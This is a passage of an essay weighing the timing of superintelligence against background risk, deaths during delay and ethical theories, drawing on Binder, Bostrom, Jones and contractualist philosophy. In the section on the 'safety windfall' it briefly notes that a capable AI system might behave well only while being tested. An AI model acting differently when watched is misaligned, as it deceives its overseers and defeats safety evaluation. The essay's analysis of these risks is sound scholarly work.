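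Ord compares progress with slightly earlier progress, never with stagnation, so his argument doesn't rule out a more modest defence of progress. If a society that stops advancing starts to decline, it may need to keep advancing to survive. This is a good reason to protect progress where it is fragile, but it doesn't show that a society already advancing quickly should go faster.

These arguments are also hard to apply to AI, because Ord considers advancing everything together, whereas hastening superintelligence advances one technology and may leave laws, institutions and safety research where they were. Advocates can reply that AI would also bring forward protective technologies such as better vaccines. But as the Substack essay acknowledges, it is hard to advance only the safe parts of science. Early nuclear physicists, for example, could not be sure that their research would lead to bombs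 able to destroy cities.

### The danger of waiting

Waiting can endanger humanity as well as lose value, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation before superintelligence arrived. Such threats are part of background risk, the yearly chance of death or catastrophe while people wait for a transition. If superintelligence would remove that risk, people who care only about the long future have a reason to hurry.

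*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) develops this idea into a general case for faster technological progress. In its basic model, the yearly risk depends on how advanced technology is, so the total risk depends on how long humanity spends at each level. If one dangerous level carries a risk of 0.2% a year, spending 50 years there gives about a 9.5% chance of catastrophe, while spending 25 years gives about 4.9%. If no later level is ever safe enough, catastrophe is eventually certain whether or not progress speeds up.

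They also argue that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on protection. Risk may therefore rise at first and then fall, as some kinds of pollution have done in countries that grew rich. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve. Growth can then reduce total risk even if each new technology is dangerous, because people become willing to pay for safety sooner.

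The benefit in their worked example is small. They set today's risk at 0.1% a year, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, and find a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. A one-off risk of 1.1% from the jump itself would cancel the whole benefit.

The argument also depends on policy and safety technology keeping up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, so they fall behind when other technology speeds up. The chance of long-term survival then drops from above zero to zero. This is close to what many people fear about AI. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, nevertheless uses their paper to suggest that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". The paper can't support that claim by itself, because its main result is about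 speeding up all technology.

Speed doesn't reduce dangers that come from taking a step rather than from waiting to take it, either. If building superintelligence is equally risky whenever it happens, building it sooner leaves the risk unchanged, and if rushing makes it more dangerous, building it sooner raises the risk. In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. Stopping altogether would therefore usually be a mistake, but growth can also be too fast.

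### When to launch

Binder's timing model, published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021, combines background risk and transition risk. Binder assumes that humanity can build superintelligence whenever it likes. If the system is aligned, humanity reaches a long, wonderful future, and if not, humanity goes extinct. Waiting makes alignment more likely but exposes humanity to background risk, and the only aim is to maximise the chance of reaching the long future. Binder's rule is to keep waiting as long as another year raises the chance of alignment by a larger proportion than that year's background risk.

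As an illustration, suppose the transition risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth of its value each year, while the background existential risk is 0.1% a year. After *t* years, the transition risk is 0.2 × 0.9<sup>*t*</sup>, and the chance that humanity has survived the wait is 0.999<sup>*t*</sup>. The chance of reaching the long future is therefore

0.999<sup>*t*</sup> × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9<sup>*t*</sup>).

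Waiting for the first year is worthwhile because it cuts the transition risk from 20% to 18%, while the background risk for that year is only about 0.1%. Each later year brings a smaller reduction. Waiting stops being worthwhile when that reduction, a tenth of the remaining transition risk, is about equal to the background risk, which happens when the transition risk falls just below 1%. The transition risk is 1.05% after 28 years and 0.94% after 29, so the best time to launch is after about 29 years.

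If the background risk is 1% a year, waiting stops being worthwhile much sooner, at a transition risk of about 9%. The best time to launch is then after about eight years.

| Years waited | Transition risk at launch | Chance of the long future, background risk 0.1% | Chance of the long future, background risk 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 8 | 8.6% | 90.7% | **84.3%** |
| 20 | 2.4% | 95.6% | 79.8% |
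| 29 | 0.94% | **96.2%** | 74.0% |
| 50 | 0.10% | 95.0% | 60.4% |
| 100 | under 0.001% | 90.5% | 36.6% |

With the lower background risk, launching immediately is worse than launching on the best date by 16 percentage points, while launching 21 years after that date is worse by about one. Someone unsure of the right date should therefore err on the side of waiting. But with the higher background risk, a 29-year wait is worse than launching immediately.

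Which column is more accurate depends mostly on the risk from human-made dangers. Ord uses the fossil record to put the risk of natural extinction below one in 1,000 per century, or about 0.001% a year. If that were the only danger, the best time to launch in this example would be after about 73 years. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases are the main reasons to use a higher figure, but there is no comparable record for estimating the risk they pose.

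Binder also points out that a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. Suppose a government sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction, while humanity faces 0.1%. The government would want to launch after eight years, giving humanity a 90.7% chance of the long future instead of the 96.2% it could have had. Better safety techniques could backfire by making the launch safe enough for that government but not yet for everyone else.

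### Whether waiting makes the transition safer

The 29-year answer also assumes that the transition risk falls by a tenth each year. If it fell by only 1% of its value a year, the best launch would come after about 79 years, with the risk still at 9%. If it fell by less than about 0.4% a year, it would be best to launch at once and accept the full 20% risk. So people who expect safety research to reduce the risk quickly and people who think it is nearly useless can both favour an earlier launch than people who expect slow progress.

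No one has measured how quickly safety research reduces the danger from AI. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes this rate the central unknown in a model of a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, building stronger AI and safety research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% at full speed and about 40% under a strict safety regime. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and calculates that each month of safety research would have to remove about 8% of all later danger to produce the improvement. This estimate rests on the forecasters' judgement.

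The effect of a delay also depends on what people do during it. In Gan's model, a company that pauses learns about safety at half its usual speed if it gives all its computing power to customers, and about 2.7 times its usual speed if it gives all of it to safety research. When the company pauses also matters, because existing AI systems pose a background risk. A year's pause near the start adds little danger, since those systems are still fairly weak, but the same pause with much stronger systems in use could add a great deal. Advocates of delay therefore need to say who will do the safety research and when, as well as how long the delay should last.

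Binder's model gives no weight to anything that happens before superintelligence is launched. At about 60 million deaths a year, about 1.7 billion people would die during a 29-year wait, and superintelligence might have saved many of them. On the impersonal view, that loss is tiny beside a future of a billion years. Bostrom recognised in 2003 that someone who cares mainly about existing people would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the near certainty that many of them will die of old age first. In 2026 he published a new calculation for the people alive now.

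## The cost of delay for people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper, Bostrom calculates how much those deaths strengthen the case for developing superintelligence sooner if only people alive now count.

Bostrom responds to the claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" as well. He compares building it to surgery, whereas some critics compare it to Russian roulette. A patient with advanced heart disease may die on the operating table, but the disease will kill them without the operation, and they will gain many healthy years if the operation succeeds. They could wait for a better surgeon, but they might die first.

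The comparison works for one person's lifespan, but when a patient dies in surgery, their family and the rest of the world live on, whereas a failed launch would leave no survivors. Bostrom's calculation omits this difference because it measures only the length and quality of life that people alive today can expect.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average.

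Let *x* be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If life after the launch is also better, each of its years counts for more and the limit rises. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the limit is much lower:

| Quality of life after launch | Highest risk worth taking, 1,400 years left | Highest risk worth taking, 60 years left |
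|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

Critics object that the same calculation would justify killing 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered that he doesn't call a 97% risk acceptable. He meant only that, under his assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below that. He added more realistic models because this one leaves out so much. Its biggest omission is the option of launching later.

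### When to launch

Waiting gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but some people die during the wait. The next model weighs these against each other, using five quantities:

- *t* is the number of years until launch.
- *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- *m*<sub>1</sub> is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
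- *p*<sub>0</sub> is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, *r* = −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105.

After *t* years the risk has fallen to *p* = *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. A person's expected remaining years are then

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>(1 − *p*)/*m*<sub>1</sub>.

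The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

To find the best date, consider a slightly longer wait. For each extra year of waiting, a person gains one year of ordinary life, plus *rp*/*m*<sub>1</sub> expected years because the launch becomes safer. They lose *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*)/*m*<sub>1</sub> expected years because they may die before it happens. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gain equals the loss:

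1 + *rp*/*m*<sub>1</sub> = *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*)/*m*<sub>1</sub>

Multiplying by *m*<sub>1</sub> and solving for *p* gives the risk at which to launch:

*p* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

The best wait is the time it takes for the risk to fall from *p*<sub>0</sub> to that level:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

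If the risk is already at or below that level, the best choice is to launch at once.

If risk falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 0.0243/0.1304, or about 18.6%. That means waiting about 8 months if risk starts at 20% and about 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. The launch level is the same in both cases because the gain and loss from waiting a little longer depend only on the current risk. With the same safety progress and a 20% starting risk, the impersonal calculation based on Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gave a wait of 29 years.

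The table shows the best wait for other starting risks and rates of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
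| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years instead of 31.4 for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, an error that a reader found by recoding the model.)

The eight-month wait depends on the simplifying assumption of a constant 2.5% death rate, which makes waiting look deadlier than it is. In a population of eight billion, that rate would mean about 200 million deaths a year. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. Most people are many years from the ages at which death rates are high, so few of them would die during a short wait.

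If *m*<sub>0</sub> is 0.8% instead of 2.5%, the launch level falls from 18.6% to about 6%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 20% rises from 8 months to about 11 years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, since people alive now will die at a higher rate as they get older, and shorter still if a nuclear war or a pandemic is likely. The person-affecting view would still favour launching much sooner than the 29 years of the impersonal calculation, but not almost immediately.

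### How other assumptions change the wait

The basic model gives every year of life equal weight, whenever it comes. If people care less about later years, the centuries after a successful launch lose most of their value, while dying soon remains nearly as bad. Discounting therefore favors a longer wait. With a starting risk of 50% and no safety progress, a discount rate of 3% a year changes the best choice from launching now to never launching.

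Better lives after the launch strengthen the case for launching sooner, because people lose more by waiting. If the improvement is large enough, discounting also becomes a reason to hurry, since impatient people want their better lives sooner. But even if life after the launch were infinitely good, waiting would be worthwhile at any risk above about 34%, assuming 3% discounting and risk that falls by a tenth each year, because waiting would still improve people's chances of reaching that life.

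Bostrom also allows for extra years mattering less to someone who already expects many. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. His main estimate of this effect, taken from health economics, still implies a fairly high tolerance for risk. A person with that tolerance would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double the total value of their remaining years. Many people would refuse that gamble too, and they should want to wait longer than he calculates.

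These are the waits if risk falls by a tenth each year:

| Assumptions | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | none | 6.7 years |
| 3% discounting, life ten times as good | none | 4.1 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good, extra years matter less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

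An average also hides conflicts between people. In the basic model, someone with five years left would accept any risk up to about 65%, so they should want an immediate launch if the risk is 50%. Someone with sixty years left should want to wait nearly 13 years, until the risk has fallen to about 13%. People who are poor or miserable have less to lose, so other things being equal they should also prefer an earlier launch.

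Prioritarians hold that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom argues that they should favour an even earlier launch, since the old and the sick are badly off and cannot wait for better odds. His argument assumes that these people would get the benefits. A poor person who expects to receive the new treatments decades after everyone else has much less reason to accept the risk.

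Some people think a life is complete at about seventy and further years add little. On this "full cup" view, the old have little to gain from a launch, while the young could lose the normal lifespan they otherwise expect, so waiting longer would be better. Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks extra years seem unattractive mainly when they bring illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would value the thousandth year as much as the eighty-first.

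### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Until developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Bostrom doesn't distinguish sharply from superintelligence, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once AGI exists, they can test it before anyone launches it and use its abilities to help make it safe. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this point, followed by slower progress as researchers run out of easy problems.

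In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes possible, then 25% a year for one year, then 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years. At the 5% rate, the remaining risk falls by less than a quarter over the next five years.

If AGI is five years away, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until then, the risk will be about 39% when AGI arrives. Under the assumptions in the last row of the table above, the best pause is 1.3 years, after which developers launch with a risk of about 20%.

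Bostrom summarizes the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He suggests moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to slow down during the final stages of scaling up and deployment, when a short pause would do the most good. He doesn't think the models support any particular policy by themselves, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire.

The "swift" half increases the risk at launch. If AGI is ten years away and the starting risk is again 50%, the best plan in the model is to get AGI immediately if possible, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. This plan launches ten years earlier than letting AGI arrive on schedule and then pausing for the same time, but it raises the risk at launch from about 16% to 26%. It also depends on the pause, because developers who hurried to AGI and launched without pausing would face a risk of 50%.

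Nobody yet knows whether the windfall will come. Working with the real system should help, but a capable system might behave well only while researchers are testing it.

Bostrom's last model adds safety tests, so developers can choose a launch date based on the results instead of fixing it in advance. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 95% risk would fail repeatedly, while one with a 20% risk would usually pass. In the scenario with AGI five years away, averaging over a wide range of starting risks, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. People do better with tests in every scenario, but Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act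 on the results.

### Growth, extinction and the price of safety

The economist Charles Jones asks a related question about income in his 2024 paper "The A.I. Dilemma": how long should a planner use AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction?

Suppose the AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year, compounded continuously, with a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Suppose also that a year of life is now worth six times a year's income, and that each 1% rise in income adds 0.01 to the value of a year. Each year of AI growth then adds 0.1 to the value of every later year, while the risk reduces that value by 1% in expectation. At first the value is 6, so the expected loss is only 0.06 and the planner keeps the AI running. The expected loss rises as people get richer, because each year of life becomes more valuable. After 40 years the value reaches 10, the expected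 loss equals the gain, and the planner turns the AI off. Incomes are then about 55 times as high as at the start, but the chance of extinction over those 40 years was 33%.

This result depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. The example assumes that when a person's income doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them. If it is worth a quarter as much, the planner should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

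In Bostrom's summary of Jones's paper, the planner should accept far more risk if AI also lowers death rates. Extra money matters less as people get richer, so the case for taking large risks depends much more on longer lives than on wealth.

Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends Jones's model by allowing society to pause deployment while researchers work on safety, and by including economic growth from sources other than AI. Both changes make high risks harder to justify, since society no longer has to choose between dangerous growth and none. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, another discussion of Jones's paper, calls the assumption that society can make a collective decision about AI "a big if".

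Bostrom models safety as improving with time, while Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models it as something society can buy. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP each year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight.

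For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States effectively gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. That shows a society can accept such a cost, though people could see deaths from the pandemic around them, and most have never seen a death caused by AI.

Jones's argument fits well with Bostrom's formula. Suppose the starting risk is 50% and more money would cut it by half each year instead of by a tenth. The best delay before launch drops from 9.4 years to 3.9, the risk at launch drops from 18.6% to 3.4%, and life expectancy rises from about 910 years to about 1,230. Nobody has shown that money would speed up safety research that much. But if it could, people who want superintelligence soon for their own benefit should be among the strongest supporters of spending on safety.

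In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They don't think democratic governments can base this policy on the interests of future generations, because that argument would also demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

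### People who don't exist yet

Most criticism of Bostrom's paper concerns the people it leaves out. One critic in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compared its moral view to that of someone who would kill anybody in their way to avoid dying. The critic also argued that if earlier generations had reasoned like this, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

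Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it could be one part of a more complicated view, or one group in a "moral parliament", in which a person who is unsure about ethics gives each theory some of the votes. He also thinks governments act more as if they wanted to benefit current citizens than as if they were neutral between everyone who might ever live, since they often leave future generations with large debts. The critic pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste as counterexamples, and said that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive went on to have a happy life.

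These positions are compatible, because people can care about future generations much less than about themselves and still care a good deal. The launch date depends on how much they would give up for them.

Another reader tested this by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months and still expect to live another 1,008 years. The longer wait would cut the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%. If they would give up half their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case Bostrom considers.

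Much smaller sacrifices also lower the risk of extinction. Waiting five years instead of eight months would reduce people's life expectancy by only about 2.4% and lower the risk from 18.6% to 11.8%. So when Bostrom's basic model gives a very short wait, that result holds only for people who would give up almost nothing for future generations.

Some readers welcomed the paper. One commenter, who thinks the interests of living people should usually come before speculation about the next million years, said that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of them by delaying medical progress. The commenter accused LessWrong of avoiding this harm because it is uncomfortable to discuss. That is a fair challenge to anyone who supports a pause without counting the deaths it might cause. But the commenter admits that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. In Bostrom's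 basic model, launching at once is best if the risk is 5% and falls by a tenth each year, even with the lower death rate of 0.8%. If the risk is 20%, a long wait is better at that death rate. Much of this disagreement is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence is, rather than about whose lives count.

### What living people want

The person-affecting view also needs an account of what is good for the people it counts. Bostrom measures this by the length and quality of their lives. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) that most people want other things too. He expects that if you asked an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000, they would think the question was mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is his guess, not a survey result, but it seems more realistic than assuming that people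 want to maximise their expected years.

Häggström calls it a kind of paternalism to argue that people are confused and would accept the gamble if they thought clearly. He rejects such paternalism when trying to give people longer lives carries a 95% chance that everyone dies. He also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

Bostrom takes into account that people care about each other. An old person who would benefit from an early launch might prefer a later one for the sake of a grandchild, but the grandchild might want an earlier one for the sake of the grandparent. He thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. Häggström points out that Bostrom's analysis covers only people alive today, while he himself cares about future generations.

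The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit similarly objected in the LessWrong discussion that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had put aside for possible future work. But if it is good for people to get what they want, a living person's wish that humanity survive also counts under the person-affecting view. That wish is a reason to wait longer, even for someone who gives no weight to the interests of people who don't exist yet.

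Häggström is also angry about what he calls the paper's "deniability clause". He thinks it lets Bostrom present a case for rushing ahead and then say he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom does state this restriction clearly, near the beginning and in the conclusion, where he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy". But politicians or AI executives who hear only the analogy will not know what Bostrom left out.

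### Longer lives and safer AI

The models assume that death rates fall as soon as a launch succeeds, although new treatments could take decades to develop, test and distribute. If the death rate stayed at 2.5% for 20 years after a successful launch and then fell to the lower level, people could still expect to live about 865 more years. With risk falling by a tenth each year, this delay would lower the risk at which it is best to launch only from 18.6% to 18.3%, because an earlier launch would still bring the treatments forward by the same amount.

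The amount of life people gain matters far more. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would be best to wait until the risk had fallen to about 6%, which would take nearly 11 years from a starting risk of 20%. The result also depends on who gets the treatments. If only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years and everyone else lived as they do now, the average person would gain about four and a half hours. A launch would then raise average life expectancy only if the risk were below about 1 in 80,000.

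Bostrom's models also leave out outcomes worse than death. One reader argued that an AI that obeyed a few powerful people could let them keep everyone else in servitude forever. If that future would be worse than death, even a small chance of it could outweigh a large chance of a longer life.

Several readers wanted Bostrom to consider other ways to extend life, such as longevity medicine or cryonics, the freezing of people who have died in the hope of reviving them later. In one example in his paper, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. It could then make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, since most people alive now could expect to survive until then. But as one reader objected, Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models safety progress in great detail. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity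 has been slow and that cryonics faces great social obstacles. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, which he sees as another reason to pause as late as possible. He also agreed that if people could become safe from both ageing and global catastrophe, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach.

Every version of the model also needs a forecast of how quickly safety research will reduce the risk, and slower progress than forecast can become a reason to accept more risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and planners expect it to fall by a tenth each year. They wait 9.4 years for it to reach 18.6%, but it actually falls by only 1% a year and is still about 46%. If they now expect the slow progress to continue, then under the basic formula they should launch immediately, at more than twice the risk they had planned for,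 because at that rate any risk below 69% is worth taking.

This follows from the assumption that the only choices are to launch or to wait while safety improves at the expected rate. A patient whose surgeon wasn't getting any better would look for another surgeon or another treatment. Planners could likewise spend more on safety, try a different approach to building AI, or put the money into medicine that doesn't require superintelligence.

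## Harming some people for the benefit of others

The models in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* average the remaining years of everyone alive, and that average can rise even if most of those people die. His tables treat the risk of a launch as the chance that it kills everyone, but he adds in footnote 21 that one could instead treat it as the expected fraction of humanity that dies.

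A reader objected to what this implies. If a launch killed 97% of people and the other 3% lived for 1,400 years, the average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years. That is more than the 40 years people have left without superintelligence, so the simplest model favours the launch, although it kills 7.76 billion people and benefits 240 million. The model gives the same score to three very different plans:

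| Plan | What happens | Each person's chance of 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| Shared gamble | 97% chance that everyone dies, 3% chance that everyone lives | 3% |
| Lottery | A random 97% of people die | 3% |
| Fixed list | A known 97% of people die | 0% for people on the list, 100% for the rest |

The reader argued that nearly everyone would find the lottery horrifying, but that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the shared gamble is worse, because the lottery leaves survivors who can have children. The problem also arises at risks lower than 97%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the basic model is when it reaches 32%. A lottery with the same odds would kill about 2.5 billion people.

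Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of humanity differently from allowing technology to advance, even if the consequences are equally good. This is a fair point, because people may be horrified by the killing rather than the odds. But most people would surely still refuse if nobody were killed deliberately and the launch instead gave off a poison certain to kill a random 97% of people. Bostrom also pointed out that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, and some egalitarians object to that.

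### Equal chances and unequal outcomes

An act can be judged ex ante, by people's prospects beforehand, or ex post, by what actually happens to each of them. Ex ante, the gamble and the lottery are the same, and only the fixed list treats people unequally. Ex post, the lottery is as unequal as the list, because a few people get centuries of life and everyone else is dead. The gamble never produces that inequality, since either everyone wins or everyone loses.

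Much of the philosophical debate about this takes place within contractualism, the view that an act is right only if one can justify it to each person. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, discusses an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which a virus will kill a million children unless doctors give them one of three vaccines:

- **Vaccine 1** saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
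- **Vaccine 2** gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
- **Vaccine 3** saves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail for 1,000 children whom the doctors can identify.

About 1,000 children would die with either Vaccine 2 or Vaccine 3, but Frick would choose Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3. He reasons that someone who cared only about one particular child would choose Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1. If a healthy life is worth 10 and a life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, Vaccine 1 is worth 8 to each child, while Vaccine 2, with its 99.9% chance of a healthy life, is worth 9.99. If a child given Vaccine 2 dies, the doctors can truthfully tell the parents that they chose what was best for that child given what they knew. They couldn't say this to the parents of the 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 was certain to fail.

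If only years of life count, the same justification would cover the shared gamble and the lottery. Rüger rejects that justification, using another example. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and will kill them all unless you choose where he shoots. Twenty-five boxes have thick glass, so the hostages in them would survive the shots but be permanently disfigured, with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. The last box has ordinary glass, and a shot would kill the hostage inside, Zeta. Contractualists would have him shoot at the 25, because no single disfigurement is nearly as bad as Zeta's death.

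Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the last one. Shooting at that box gives each hostage a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed, which is worth about 9.62. Shooting at the other boxes is worth about 9.52. Ex ante reasoning now favours killing the person in the last box, and Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change what is right.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that a person's complaint should weaken only if the harm was objectively unlikely, not merely because nobody knew whom it would hit. Much of the uncertainty about launching an AI system is ignorance rather than objective chance, since a finished system may already be one that would kill everyone, though nobody knows it. Taken strictly, the argument would give everyone a full complaint against the launch of a system that was in fact deadly. But developers can't act on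 a fact they don't know, so they would still have to rely on estimates.

Zameska, in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, gives priority to the complaints of people we know will exist over complaints that may turn out to belong to no one. A lottery that kills 1% of people is certain to have victims, even if nobody can name them yet, while a gamble with a 1% risk of killing everyone may have none. That seems a good reason to prefer the gamble. It is a poor reason when both figures are 97%, because the gamble will then almost certainly kill everyone.

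A gamble may wrong people even if it succeeds. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. On that view, people who survived a dangerous launch could still complain about the danger.

If everyone had equal prospects, nobody could complain that the planners favoured some people over others, but a real transition wouldn't give people equal prospects. If a launch carries a 20% risk of death, someone who has 40 years left and will never receive the new treatments can expect only 32 more years. The launch isn't in that person's interest, however much it raises average life expectancy.

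### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

According to the doctrine of double effect, an act that would be wrong if the harm were intended may be permissible if the harm is only foreseen. In the standard example, one pilot bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the explosion will kill civilians nearby. Another pilot kills the same number of civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender. Under the doctrine, the second pilot acts wrongly because his plan depends on the deaths. The first pilot's act may be permissible, but only if destroying the factory is important enough.

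One test is whether the benefit depends on the harm or the harm is only a side effect. Human extinction, the largest danger of the transition, would be a side effect, because no developer needs it to cure cancer. A taxi driver's lost income is also a side effect, because a company that sells driverless rides doesn't need the driver to earn less. But researchers who secretly infect people to finish a trial sooner do need the infections, and a safety campaigner who let a faulty AI system kill people to frighten governments into regulating it would need the deaths.

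Critics object that almost any harm can become a side effect if one describes the plan narrowly enough. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the second pilot needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. Warren Quinn answered that the pilot's plan still uses the civilians, whatever he wants to happen to them. Quinn's version also seems to cover an AI company that trains a system on illustrators' pictures and then sells a substitute for their work. The company's plan uses the illustrators even though it doesn't need them to lose their jobs.

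Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that intentions affect permissibility at all. If a pilot asks whether he may drop a bomb, it would be odd to answer that it depends on what he intends by dropping it. His intentions may show what kind of person he is, but the same people will die whatever he intends. Even if she is wrong, the doctrine of double effect helps little in judging the risk of extinction, because calling that risk a side effect leaves open whether the expected benefit is large enough to justify it.

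### Deaths from haste and deaths from delay

When Andreessen calls slowing AI a form of murder, he treats allowing deaths as causing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Philippa Foot's distinction between the two. People do harm if they start a harmful sequence of events or keep one going. They allow harm if they fail to stop such a sequence, or if they remove something that would have stopped it. By this test, developers who launch a deadly system do harm, while a government that declines to pay for cancer research allows it.

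A law that forbids research is harder to classify. In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter argued that slowing medical progress isn't a harm, since nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before discovering a cure. Another replied that a government that enforces a pause is more like someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head while a patient dies. Matthew Hanser puts cases like the surgeon's in a separate category, preventing people from being saved. He thinks this is normally no worse than allowing harm, but is worse if the resources the victim needs don't belong to the person who withholds them. A government that closed a private laboratory just before it finished a cure would be withholding resources that weren't its own. Andreessen's charge therefore has some force against a ban, but very little against people who merely decline to hurry.

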